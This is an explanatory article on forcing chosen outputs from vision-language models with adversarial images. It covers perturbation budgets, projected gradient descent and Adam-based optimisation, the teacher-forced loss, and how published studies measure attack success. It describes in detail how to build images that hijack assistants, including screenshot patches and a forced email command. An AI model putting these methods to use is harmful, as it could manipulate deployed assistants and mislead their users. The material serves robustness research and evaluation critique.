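# Forcing a chosen output, token by token, from a vision-language model with an adversarial image

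## How a vision-language model turns an image into tokens, and what an adversarial image is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and generates text in reply. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered on purpose to make a model respond wrongly. The changes are usually too small for a person to notice. Some attackers will accept any wrong answer, but others want the model to write a particular sentence. Whether an altered image can force that exact sentence, and what limits this control, depends a good deal on how a VLM produces text.

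### From pixels to an answer

Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a vision-language model (VLM) into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a connecting part lets the language model use those vectors, and the language model generates the text. *Hawkeye* (2026), which presents a VLM for illegible text, treats this design as standard.

LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a simple example that many attack studies use. It receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. The improved version, LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*), takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, or 338,688 numbers. The encoder cuts the image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each.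 According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), each vector has 1,024 numbers, and a projection layer converts it to a vector of 5,120 numbers, the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words.

These vectors are the visual embeddings. Papers often call them "visual tokens", which is a little misleading. An ordinary token is a word or part of a word from a finite list called the vocabulary, and the model looks up a fixed vector for it. A visual embedding is calculated from pixel values and need not match any of those fixed vectors. The language model still handles both alike. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL as going into the model's context "like the embedding of any other token".

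Newer models vary the details. Gemma 3 takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, computes 4,096 patch vectors and averages them down to 256, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one and also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) traces a shift in encoders from one fixed input size towards the image's own resolution. The main alternative is to cut a large image into tiles. An older design, OpenFlamingo, keeps the image vectors out of the text sequence and feeds them into the language model through extra cross-attention layers. In all of these designs, anyone with the model's weights can still compute how a small change in a pixel changes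 the output, which is what an attacker needs.

The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has between 10,000 and several hundred thousand entries (Fort, 2023, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*). A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks one token, which is added to the input for the next step. This repeats until the model predicts the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, a vocabulary entry that marks the end of the answer (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*). The model learns during training when to predict EOS, so an attacker who wants nothing after the chosen sentence must also control that token.

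Write $x$ for the image, $q$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of an answer, with EOS as the last. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid x,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}P(y_i \mid x,q,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the image, the prompt and all earlier tokens. Because every factor depends on the image, a single altered image can influence every token in the output.

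The output also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Beam search, which keeps several candidate answers at each step, is less common in this field. Suppose an attacker has raised each of ten target tokens to a probability of 0.9, given the ones before it. Greedy decoding produces the target on every run, because no other token can be more probable. Sampling produces it on about 35 runs in 100, since 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.35. With 0.99 per token, the figure rises to about 90. But if another token is even slightly more probable than the target token at one position, greedy decoding picks it, and every later step starts from a context that the attacker did not plan for.

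### Altering the image within a budget

The attacker adds a small positive or negative number to each pixel value in the original image. Together, these numbers are called the perturbation. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single value. Papers write it as a fraction because software usually rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3 per cent of the full range. A red value of 3 can only end up between 0 and 11, because pixel values cannot go below 0. The limit applies separately to each of the 338,688 values in a LLaVA-1.5 image, and the attacker can change all of them at once.

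Budgets differ between studies, and an attack that succeeds at one budget may fail at a smaller one. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) used only 1/255 and 4/255 because they wanted changes that an honest user wouldn't notice. Wang and colleagues tested 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Image files store whole numbers, so an attack also has to work after rounding. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) round their images to integers after optimisation. At a budget of 1/255, each value can then only go down by one, stay the same or go up by one.

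A patch attack limits the area of the change instead of its size. The attacker can set the pixels inside a small square to any values but can't change the rest of the image. Bailey and colleagues studied patches because someone who controls one picture on a web page could target an assistant that works from screenshots of the whole page. They tested patches in a fixed position and patches whose position varied at random. Patches are plainly visible, so they pose a different threat from imperceptible perturbations.

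How an attacker finds the right changes to an image depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, as anyone does with an open model, and can compute how each pixel affects each output probability. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit images and read the answers. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes something in between, white-box access to the vision encoder alone. This is realistic because developers often build on published encoders. Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and Keye-VL-2.0, for example, all use encoders from the SigLIP family, though not identical copies. Even an attacker with full white-box access may not control the text prompt, since in many scenarios the user types it. *Attention Hijacking* (2026), which assumes full white-box access, therefore also requires one image to produce the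 same target response when the question changes.

Schlarmann and Hein describe two possible aims for an attack. In an untargeted attack, the attacker makes the correct caption as improbable as possible and accepts any other output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the output and makes it as probable as possible by lowering a loss that falls as the target tokens become more probable.

The usual tool for both is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient has one number for each pixel value, which shows in which direction and how strongly a small change to that value would move the loss. PGD moves every value a small step in the helpful direction, then projects any value that exceeds the budget back to the nearest allowed value. For example, if the red value that started at 120 has a limit of 128, and a step would take it from 127 to 129, PGD sets it to 128. PGD then computes the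 gradient at the new image and repeats these steps, often hundreds or thousands of times.

Forcing a chosen caption takes far more of these cycles than degrading a correct one. Schlarmann and Hein ran an adaptive form of PGD on OpenFlamingo with 100 photographs and a budget of 1/255. The untargeted attack roughly halved caption quality between the first and tenth iterations (CIDEr, a similarity score, fell from 73.88 to 38.57), while the targeted attack had not succeeded once by the tenth. The target caption appeared in 12 per cent of outputs after 100 iterations and in 83 per cent after 5,000. OpenFlamingo is a 2023 model and those rates are out of date, but the difficulty has persisted. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that plain PGD failed to force exact outputs from LLaVA, and they switched to another optimiser. Bailey and colleagues had already used PGD successfully on a LLaVA model,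 so the failure was probably due more to particular settings than to the method itself.

### Why an optimiser gets more purchase on pixels than on words

An attacker could also leave the image alone and search for an unusual string of text to add to the prompt, but this is difficult because text is discrete. A gradient can show which way to move a word's vector, but there is usually no word at the resulting point, and the nearest real one may have a quite different effect. Text attacks therefore try out substitutions or relax the constraint that each token be a single vocabulary entry. For instance, *GhostPrompt* (2026) optimises "soft" tokens, which are weighted mixtures of vocabulary entries, but these must still be converted into real text before anyone can type them. Pixel values can be adjusted in fine steps, and many thousands of small changes, each with little effect alone, can add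 up to a large one.

Continuous inputs also give an attacker more bits to control than text does. Fort measured the difference in language models that take no images. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives an attacker about 16 bits, while the vector that represents that token inside a small model holds 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. In experiments on a model with 70 million parameters, Fort needed about eight freely chosen input tokens to dictate one output token, but only about one twenty-fourth of a single token's vector to do the same. Per bit of input, the two methods were within a factor of two of each other. This suggests that changing the vectors works better because they contain more bits, and that each of those bits gives not much more control than a bit of text. The comparison applies only partly to images, because Fort set the vectors directly and without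 limits, whereas an image attacker has to influence them through the encoder, often with only small changes to the pixels.

Evidence from actual VLMs supports the same conclusion. Bailey and colleagues' adversarial images outperformed text attacks found with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a leading method at the time, on the same LLaVA model. In a weaker test, Wang and colleagues found that random noise on the image shifted the output probabilities more than swapping words for synonyms did. The test is weaker because no attacker chose either change, and it is hard to say what strength of noise is equivalent to a synonym.

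### Four degrees of targeting

"Forcing a chosen output" can mean several things, which an example helps distinguish. Suppose the photograph shows a park bench, the prompt asks for a description, and the model answers "A wooden bench stands under a tree." when the image is unaltered. The attacker wants to force a target sequence, meaning an exact series of tokens, which here is "The train to Oslo leaves at noon."

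The strictest aim is for the model to write only those seven words and then stop. Bailey and colleagues apply this standard to their fixed-string attack, since a web address with one wrong character is useless to a fraudster.

An attacker may force only the opening words of an answer, such as "The train to Oslo". Ordinary next-token prediction is then likely to supply a plausible continuation, perhaps "is waiting at the platform." *GhostPrompt* relies on this effect. Forcing only the opening takes less computation than forcing the whole answer because the optimiser has fewer tokens to fix.

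The phrase may also appear anywhere in the output, as in "A wooden bench stands under a tree. The train to Oslo leaves at noon. Leaves cover the ground." Schlarmann and Hein count this as a success. *Hidden Tail* (2025) uses a related design that forces only a later part of the answer. It keeps the beginning faithful to the picture, then makes the model repeat one special token while keeping the score of EOS low, so that the answer grows longer and wastes computing time.

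All of these are forms of token-level targeting, which fixes particular tokens in a particular order. Semantic targeting fixes only what the answer is about. "A departure board shows a midday service to the Norwegian capital" would count, although it has almost no words in common with the target. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, a VLM describes a tank as an ambulance, which is a success in this sense. The match can be loose. In an example from *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025), the target caption was "An elephant with an open mouth lifts his trunk", and GPT-4's answer to the adversarial image described an elephant partly under water but left out the mouth and the trunk.

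## How studies decide that the target was produced

An attack success rate is the share of trials that meet a study's own criterion for success. Some researchers compare the output with the target character by character, while others ask a second language model whether the attack worked, so 90 per cent success rates from two studies can measure different things.

### Comparing the words

Exact match requires the output to equal the target, with nothing missing or added. Bailey and colleagues apply this rule to their fixed-string attack, ignoring only blank space at either end. In the park bench example, the target is "The train to Oslo leaves at noon." If the model writes that sentence and then continues, the attack has failed, so the rule also tests whether the attacker controlled the end of the answer. The drawback is that an output with one wrong letter counts the same as one that has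 nothing to do with the target.

Prefix match counts an attack as a success if the output begins with the target, whatever comes next. This suits attacks that force an opening and leave the rest to the model. However, the model could write the sentence about Oslo, then add "That is not what the picture shows, though", and the attack would still count as a success.

Schlarmann and Hein use containment, an even looser criterion that lets the target appear anywhere in the output. The target might appear in the middle of an accurate description of the photograph, which could make a reader suspicious or make the planted sentence more believable, but the success rate is the same in both cases.

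An ordered token match gives partial credit by measuring the share of the target's tokens that appear in the output in the right order. Gaps are allowed, so the output "The last train that goes to Oslo usually leaves the station at noon" scores 100%.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the output into the target. People usually count edits by character, but they can also count by word. A distance of zero is a perfect match. There is no fixed maximum, so a distance of 12 is hard to interpret without knowing the target's length.

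BLEU-4 comes from machine translation. It takes the single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in the output and works out what proportion of each also occurs in the target. With $p_1$ to $p_4$ for those proportions, the score is

$$\text{BLEU-4}=100\cdot b\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $b$ is a penalty for outputs shorter than the target. Schlarmann and Hein first cut the output to the same number of words as the target, so extra text at the end costs nothing.

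### Comparing the meaning

Embedding similarity compares the output and the target as vectors rather than word by word. A text encoder produces the vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Many VLM studies use the text encoders of CLIP, a model trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Attack* that the score is hard to interpret. If an attack raises the similarity from 40 to 45 per cent, the output has moved a little closer to the target, but nobody can tell from the score whether a person would judge the attack successful.

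Another language model determines judged success by reading the output and answering a question about it. This judge can recognise a paraphrase, which no word-based measure does reliably, but the result depends heavily on the exact question and on what the judge is given to read.

The table shows scores for five invented outputs compared with the Oslo sentence. Each word is treated as one token, and capitalization and punctuation are ignored. The last two rows give expected scores, because the real ones would depend on the encoder and the judge.

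| | Perfect | Extra words | One wrong word | Paraphrase | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The train to Oslo leaves at noon. | The train to Oslo leaves at noon. Bring a warm coat. | The train to Bergen leaves at noon. | A midday rail service departs for Norway's capital. | A wooden bench stands under a tree. |
| Exact match | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Prefix match | yes | yes | no | no | no |
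| Containment | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Ordered token match | 7/7 | 7/7 | 6/7 | 0/7 | 0/7 |
| Edit distance in words | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| BLEU-4, output cut to 7 words | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity | 1 | high | high | fairly high | low, but probably above 0 |
| Judge asked whether the meaning is the same | yes | probably yes | unclear | probably yes | no |

Some of these scores are odd. The sentence about Bergen has six of the seven words right but gets a BLEU-4 of zero, because every run of four words includes the wrong one. If the mistake came at the end instead ("leaves at nine"), the score would be 81. Cutting the output to length raises the BLEU-4 of the one with extra words from 57 to 100. If the advice about the coat came first, the cut would remove the last four words of the target and BLEU-4 would be zero, but the output would still count as a success under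 containment. The paraphrase has a larger edit distance from the target than the honest description of the bench does.

### Where the measures disagree in published results

Counting only exact matches can understate an attack's success. As a comparison for their images, Bailey and colleagues optimised a suffix of 32 text tokens to make LLaVA write a fixed 58-character sentence whatever the user asked. The suffix produced an exact match for only 13.5 per cent of test prompts, but most responses contained the complete target followed by some incorrect tokens. The mean edit distance was 11.82, which implies a mean of about 13.7 for the inexact responses, since exact matches have a distance of zero.

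If the output only had to contain the target, the same text attack would have succeeded more than half the time. The adversarial images are still clearly better, with 99 per cent exact match at a budget of 8/255, but much of their advantage came from making the model stop after the target. Whether that matters depends on the attacker's purpose. A few stray words after a web address might not hurt the attack, or they might make the user suspicious, which is one of the group's reasons for requiring an exact match.

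Near misses like this don't explain every low score. Another of their attacks tried to make the model copy the user's message into an email command. To succeed, the output had to match the command exactly, except that the email body only had to contain the user's message somewhere. Text suffixes scored 0 per cent, with a mean edit distance of 93.69. The outputs often included correct pieces of the command but failed to fill it in properly.

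Containment and BLEU-4 also diverge in Schlarmann and Hein's results for OpenFlamingo. They tried a four-word target and an eight-word target at a budget of 1/255. The short target appeared in 51.66 per cent of outputs, and BLEU-4 was 51.51. The two measures almost have to agree here, because a four-word output has only one run of four words, so BLEU-4 for a single caption is zero unless every word is right. With the longer target, only 4.0 per cent of outputs contained the whole sentence, but BLEU-4 was 10.04. When the prompt included four example images and the attacker altered those too, containment rose to 23.2 per cent and BLEU-4 to 37.50. Evidently a fair number of outputs contained long fragments of the target but not all of it. Only containment measures how often an attacker would have got the full sentence.

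### Fooling the model and hitting the target

For semantic targeting, studies also need to distinguish an incorrect description from the one the attacker chose. If the bench photograph produces "Two dogs run on a beach", the attack has made the model describe the picture incorrectly but has not produced the target.

A measure based on embeddings can show only that the model was fooled, not that the model produced the target. *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (2024) has a model describe the altered image, then ranks that description among 100 irrelevant texts by CLIP similarity. The attack counts as a success if the description is not in the top N. For one attack on Claude 3, the success rate was 18 per cent with N set to 1 and 3 per cent with N set to 10.

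Xie and colleagues have GPT-4 compare the model's text with the target and with a description of the original image. GPT-4 gives a score of 1 if the text matches the target, 0.5 if it matches neither, and 0 if the attack failed. The paper's success rate is the average of these scores. This is a strange definition for a targeted attack, because an attack whose text always matched neither would have a success rate of 50 per cent.

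Their tables report "target" and "fool" rates separately, but the target rates appear to include the half points. If they do, each target rate must be at least half the corresponding fool rate, and this holds for every attack on every model they list. On the LLaVA models, the target rate is only just above half the fool rate. Chain of Attack on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has a target rate of 14.5 per cent and a fool rate of 28.4 per cent. If that target rate includes half points, the share of true hits was about 0.6 per cent rather than 14.5. This is an inference from the numbers and could be wrong.

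Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, used the same GPT-4 judge to compare their own attack with seven others. The target rates they report are often less than half the fool rates, so they can't be averages of that kind. One of the seven, M-Attack, comes from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). It fooled UniDiffuser, a fairly small model, in 73.3 per cent of cases and hit the target in 23.1 per cent. With a budget of 16/255 and 100 images, M-Attack fooled GPT-4o in 87 per cent of cases and hit the target in 47 per cent. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 52 and 7 per cent.

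The choice of measure can change which method ranks higher. Chain of Attack fooled the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT more often than an older method called MF-ii (60.3 per cent against 49.9), but MF-ii hit the target more often (15.6 per cent against 10.6). MF-ii would therefore better suit someone who wanted a particular answer, although Chain of Attack would be the better choice for degrading the model's answers.

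CLIP similarity is a poor substitute for either rate. In the SGHA-Attack tables, the six open models' outputs for unaltered images score between 0.29 and 0.45 against unrelated targets. An average similarity of 0.6345 corresponds to a target rate of 52.3 per cent on UniDiffuser, while 0.6366 corresponds to 95.6 per cent on MiniGPT-4. Differences in how the models phrase answers may explain part of that gap, but the two measures also disagree within UniDiffuser, where one method has a higher similarity than another (0.6650 against 0.6345) and a lower target rate (48.2 per cent against 52.3).

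Judged rates also need some caution. MF-ii on UniDiffuser has a target rate of 90.0 per cent in Xie and colleagues' paper and 72.1 per cent in the SGHA-Attack paper. Both papers used a GPT-4 judge, a budget of 8/255 and 100 optimisation steps, but their set-ups differ in other respects, so the gap doesn't measure the judge's reliability. If the 90.0 per cent figure does include half points, removing them would lower it to about 82 per cent and explain roughly half of the gap.

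When a study has to use a model as the judge, people can at least check the most important results. Bailey and colleagues trained an image to make LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. String comparison couldn't score these answers, so they used GPT-3.5 to choose between versions of the image during training, but graded the final answers by hand. With only 20 test questions, each answer was worth five percentage points.

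### What VMA's success rate measures

Wang and colleagues make the strongest recent claim of token-level control. They write that imperceptible perturbations from their 2025 Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA) can "precisely manipulate each output token". They tested every combination of five prompts, ten images and ten target outputs, 500 cases in all, and report an average success rate of about 90 per cent across four open models.

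This rate is based on GPT-4o's judgments, not on exact matches with the target. GPT-4o had to say whether each response was "manipulated by target output" despite the prompt and the image, and to answer no if the response adhered to them. The published judge template has slots for the image, the prompt and the response, but none for the target. Unless GPT-4o received the target in some other way, it could only judge whether the response looked out of place.

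If this question were applied to the five outputs in the table, with the bench photograph as the image, the honest description of the bench would fail. The other four would probably all pass, including the sentence about Bergen and the paraphrase. "Two dogs run on a beach" would quite possibly pass too, although it has no connection with the target. The judge might also make the reverse error and mistake an exact match for an ordinary answer, if the target caption fitted the photograph reasonably well. The exact match rate could therefore be lower than the judged rate or, less probably, a little higher.

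The figure does support the weaker claim that VMA usually made these models write something GPT-4o judged unrelated to the picture and the question. There is also direct evidence that exact control is possible, because the paper prints outputs in which all four models, shown a photograph of pasta cooking, reproduce word for word the same caption about friends sharing a pizza. Since VMA optimises the probability of the exact target tokens, many of the other successes may well have been exact too. But the printed cases are chosen examples, so they can't show how often the match was exact, or how often a model added words after the target.

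Wang and colleagues say they used GPT-4o because their tasks were too varied to assess by hand. That is a fair reason for some of the tasks, but not for this one, because the target is a fixed string and a program can check for an exact match in one line, at no cost. The program could also have reported containment and edit distance, which would have shown how the remaining cases failed.

The success criteria for two of their other tasks are loose in the same way. In the hijacking test, the attacker wants the model to perform a task other than the one the user requested, and the judge checks only that the response doesn't fit the request. In the watermarking test, the targets were random token sequences meant to stop models from describing paintings, and the judge checks only that the response is irrelevant to the prompt. Irrelevance may be all that a painter needs from such a watermark,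 but it is weak evidence of control over tokens.

### Choices in the procedure that move the rate

A success rate needs a baseline from unaltered images. The baseline hardly matters for exact match, since no model will write a chosen web address by accident, and Bailey and colleagues found 0 per cent for their fixed string. It matters more with looser criteria. In one VMA hijacking test, the judge counted more than four in five answers to unaltered images as successes. Unlike the tables for VMA's other tasks, the table for its main test of output control gives neither a rate for unaltered images nor the perturbation budget.

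*Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies retrieval, where the model ranks images or captions instead of writing text. An attack succeeds if the target ranks first or in the top five. The paper reports each success rate with its increase over the unattacked rate. One entry is 7.50 (+6.50), so the target would have reached the top five in 1 per cent of cases without the attack.

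Decoding settings also affect the success rate. Xie and colleagues query each victim model once per image. One query is enough with greedy decoding. If a model samples its tokens, one query per image still gives a reasonable average over many images, but a rate of 50 per cent could mean either that half the images always work or that every image works half the time. The difference matters to an attacker when the victim can regenerate a response.

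The length limit on the answer can matter even more. If generation is stopped after exactly as many tokens as the target contains, any output that begins with the target counts as an exact match, and the test no longer shows whether the model would have stopped by itself. Trimming the text afterwards has a similar effect. OpenFlamingo sometimes finishes a caption, writes "Output:" and starts another, so Schlarmann and Hein discard "Output:" and everything after it. This is sensible for captioning and can only lower a containment rate, but under exact match it would turn some failures into successes.

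The tested image must also be the one that a victim would receive. Saving it as an ordinary 8-bit file can shift each pixel value by up to half a level. That is half the perturbation budget at 1/255 and a thirty-second of it at 16/255, so rounding matters more for attacks with smaller budgets. Unlike Bailey and colleagues' method, VMA's published algorithm has no rounding step and ends with continuous pixel values. Rounding may well reduce the attack's success only slightly at VMA's budgets of 4/255 and above, but confirming this would require testing the saved file.

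Finally, an optimiser produces a long series of candidate images, called checkpoints, and researchers have to choose one. Choosing the checkpoint that does best on the test prompts inflates the result, because its score is partly due to luck. If ten checkpoints each had a true success rate of 50 per cent and were tested on 100 prompts, the best would score about 58 per cent on average, assuming their errors were independent. Bailey and colleagues avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on 100 validation prompts and reporting its success on 1,000 others.

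## The optimisation that aims at every token

Gradient methods can only increase or decrease a single number. An attacker who wants the model to write a whole sentence and then stop therefore needs one number that measures how close the model is to doing so.

### The teacher-forced loss

Write $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_L$ for the target sequence, with EOS as its last token. The teacher-forced loss of a perturbation $\delta$ is

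$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(\hat y_i\mid x+\delta,\;q,\;\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{i-1}),\qquad |\delta_j|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } j$$

As before, $x$ is the original image and $q$ is the prompt. The change to the $j$-th pixel value is $\delta_j$, which must stay within the budget ε. Each term in the loss contains the probability of one target token, given the altered image, the prompt and the target tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at one in a million adds 13.8. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$ is the probability of the complete answer.

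"Teacher-forced" means that the tokens after the bar are the correct target tokens, whatever the model would have written by itself. This helps an attacker because the model can compute all $L$ probabilities in a single pass, and each one has a gradient with respect to the pixels. In real generation, the model picks a token at each step, and a gradient can't pass through that choice.

Schlarmann and Hein minimise this loss directly. Wang and colleagues write their objective as maximising the probability of the whole target, but the same image is optimal for both objectives. Bailey and colleagues sum the loss over many user prompts so that one image works for all of them.

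Bailey and colleagues had no fixed target sentence for their Eiffel Tower attack. Instead, they put the false claim into the prompt, recorded the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each step, and trained the image to reproduce those probabilities without the claim in the prompt. They did not train on the resulting words alone because the claim leaves most answers unchanged. For example, the model names the same capital of the United States with or without it, so the words of that answer carry almost no information about the claim.

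### When greedy decoding gives the exact sentence

Under greedy decoding, the output equals the target exactly when every target token ranks first in the vocabulary, given the target tokens before it. (This assumes that no two tokens tie for first place and that the length limit leaves room for the whole target.)

Suppose each target token ranks first in the context that its term of the loss uses. By induction, greedy decoding then outputs the target. At the first step the model has only the image and the prompt, so greedy decoding picks $\hat y_1$. If the first $i-1$ output tokens match the target, the model's context at step $i$ is the one in the $i$-th term of the loss. Since $\hat y_i$ ranks first in that context, greedy decoding picks it too. The match continues up to EOS, where generation stops. Conversely, suppose the output equals the target. Then the context at every step $i$ was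 a correct beginning of the target, and greedy decoding chose $\hat y_i$. Because greedy decoding always chooses the top-ranked token, $\hat y_i$ ranked first at every step.

An attacker can therefore check for an exact match with one teacher-forced pass, by confirming that every target token ranks first. The loss gives a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. If $\mathcal{L}<\ln 2\approx 0.693$, the probability of the whole target is above one half. That probability is the product of the target tokens' conditional probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so each of them must also be above one half. No other token can be as probable at any step, and greedy decoding must produce the target.

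The threshold can't be higher than ln 2, because a loss just above that allows one target token's probability to fall slightly below one half, and another token can then rank first. The attack can still succeed at a much higher loss, since a token with a probability of 0.2 ranks first if every other token is less probable. Above ln 2, an attacker therefore has to check that each target token ranks first.

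The loss can even rank two images in the wrong order. Suppose the target is "The train to Oslo leaves at noon.", counted as seven words plus EOS. One image gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.30, behind "the" at 0.35, and gives the other seven target tokens 0.99 each. Another image gives all eight target tokens 0.85 each. The first image has the lower loss, 1.27 against 1.30, but greedy decoding produces the target only with the second.

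This kind of failure is even harder to see in an average. The first image has a mean loss of only 0.16 per token, which looks like near-complete success. In *Corrupted but Correct* (2026), PGD lowered the average loss over a three-token target, but the model's greedy choice for the second token matched the target in none of the 200 cases. The attack also made the correct first token less probable. The loss improved later in the target, after teacher forcing had supplied a second token that the model would never have chosen.

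The form of the loss probably doesn't explain the stuck token. With softmax, the gradient of a token's loss term with respect to its own score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so a token at 0.01 gets about a hundred times the gradient of one at 0.99. If it still doesn't move, more likely the allowed pixel changes have little effect on its score, or they conflict with the changes that would raise other tokens' scores. *Corrupted but Correct* favours the first explanation and attributes the failure to the language model's prior expectations, which the perturbation could not shift within its budget. Its result covers only one short target, though, and another optimiser might have done better.

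### Sampling requires a lower loss

When the model samples its tokens, the chance of getting the full target is $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$. For a 20-token target, this is about 82 per cent if each token has a probability of 0.99, and about 12 per cent if each has a probability of 0.90. At a loss of ln 2, the chance is 50 per cent.

For a 95 per cent chance of producing a 20-token target, the loss has to fall to about 0.05, which corresponds to an average probability of roughly 0.997 per token. An attacker who stops optimising as soon as greedy decoding succeeds may therefore have an image that usually fails against a model that samples. The two images in the Oslo example differ completely under greedy decoding but would succeed almost equally often under sampling, at 28 and 27 per cent.

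### After the first wrong token

Suppose the model writes "The train to the" where the target has "The train to Oslo". The loss has a term for "leaves" after "The train to Oslo" but none for any word after "The train to the", so the model then continues from a prefix that the optimisation never covered.

The altered image is still in the context, so the model may return to the target sentence, for example with "The train to the city of Oslo leaves at noon." It may also invent a different destination or go back to describing the bench. The teacher-forced loss can't distinguish between these outcomes, because none of its terms apply to the actual output after the first wrong token. Covering all the alternatives in training is hardly practical, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are 49,999 ways to get just the first token wrong.

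The same dependence on earlier text can help an attacker once the model has produced the start of the target. After "The train to Oslo leaves at", an ordinary language model already gives "noon" a fair probability, so the image doesn't have to raise it as much. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is why two of their three models remained easy to control with fairly long targets, but they didn't test the explanation separately.

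### Gradient descent and the size of a step

In its usual form, PGD updates the image by

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_k))\big)$$

where $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size. A pixel value that matters a great deal to the loss moves exactly as far as one that hardly matters.

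The step size has a large effect. With a step of 0.1/255 and 20 iterations, no pixel value can move by more than 2/255, so most of a budget of 8/255 goes unused. If the step is as large as the budget, a value that starts at 120 with a limit of 8 either way can only be 112, 120 or 128, so the optimiser can't make the fine adjustments that a long target may need.

APGD, the adaptive form that Schlarmann and Hein used on OpenFlamingo, adjusts its step size during the run, so the user normally chooses only the number of iterations. The standard first step is 2ε, which can move a value from one edge of its allowed range to the other. Schlarmann and Hein cut it to ε and found that the attack became stronger. They used 500 iterations for their main tables because running more was impractical, but they expected more iterations to improve the results, as they had in a smaller test.

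Bailey and colleagues also call their method projected gradient descent, but they seem to have left out the sign function, so the same name can refer to rather different procedures. They trained the fixed-string images by stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.03 for most attacks and 3 for patches. On a scale from 0 to 1, a signed step of 3 would push every pixel value to 0 or 1, so they presumably moved each value in proportion to its gradient.

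### VMA's optimiser

VMA removes the projection. For each pixel value, let $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ be the lowest and highest values that the budget and the 0–1 range allow. VMA then writes the altered image as

$$x(z)=\underline{x}+\sigma(z)\,(\overline{x}-\underline{x}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}}$$

and optimises $z$, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function σ always lies between 0 and 1, so the image can't leave the budget. For a red value of 120 with a budget of 8/255, $z=0$ gives 120, $z=2$ gives about 126, and very large values of $z$ approach 128.

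The transformation shrinks the gradient for values near the edge of the budget, because the slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 in the middle and about 0.01 when σ reaches 0.99. A pixel that is pure black in the original picture is already at the bottom of its range, which corresponds to $z=-\infty$, so a working program has to start such pixels slightly inside the range.

VMA updates $z$ with Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. With $g_k$ for the gradient of the target's probability at step $k$, the calculation is

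$$m_k=\beta_1m_{k-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_k,\qquad v_k=\beta_2v_{k-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_k^2,\qquad z_k=z_{k-1}+\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k}+c}$$

The coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how long past gradients affect the averages, the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a gradient entry keeps the same sign and size, $z$ moves by about α at each step. If the entry keeps switching sign, $m$ stays near zero and $z$ hardly moves, whereas signed PGD would keep taking full steps back and forth.

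The plus sign in the last formula corrects the algorithm that Wang and colleagues print, which has a minus there. Since $g_k$ is the gradient of a probability that the attack is supposed to maximise, a minus would make the target less probable at every step. The PGD formula in the same paper has the correct sign, and the reported success rates would make no sense if the program used a minus, so the mistake is almost certainly only in the write-up.

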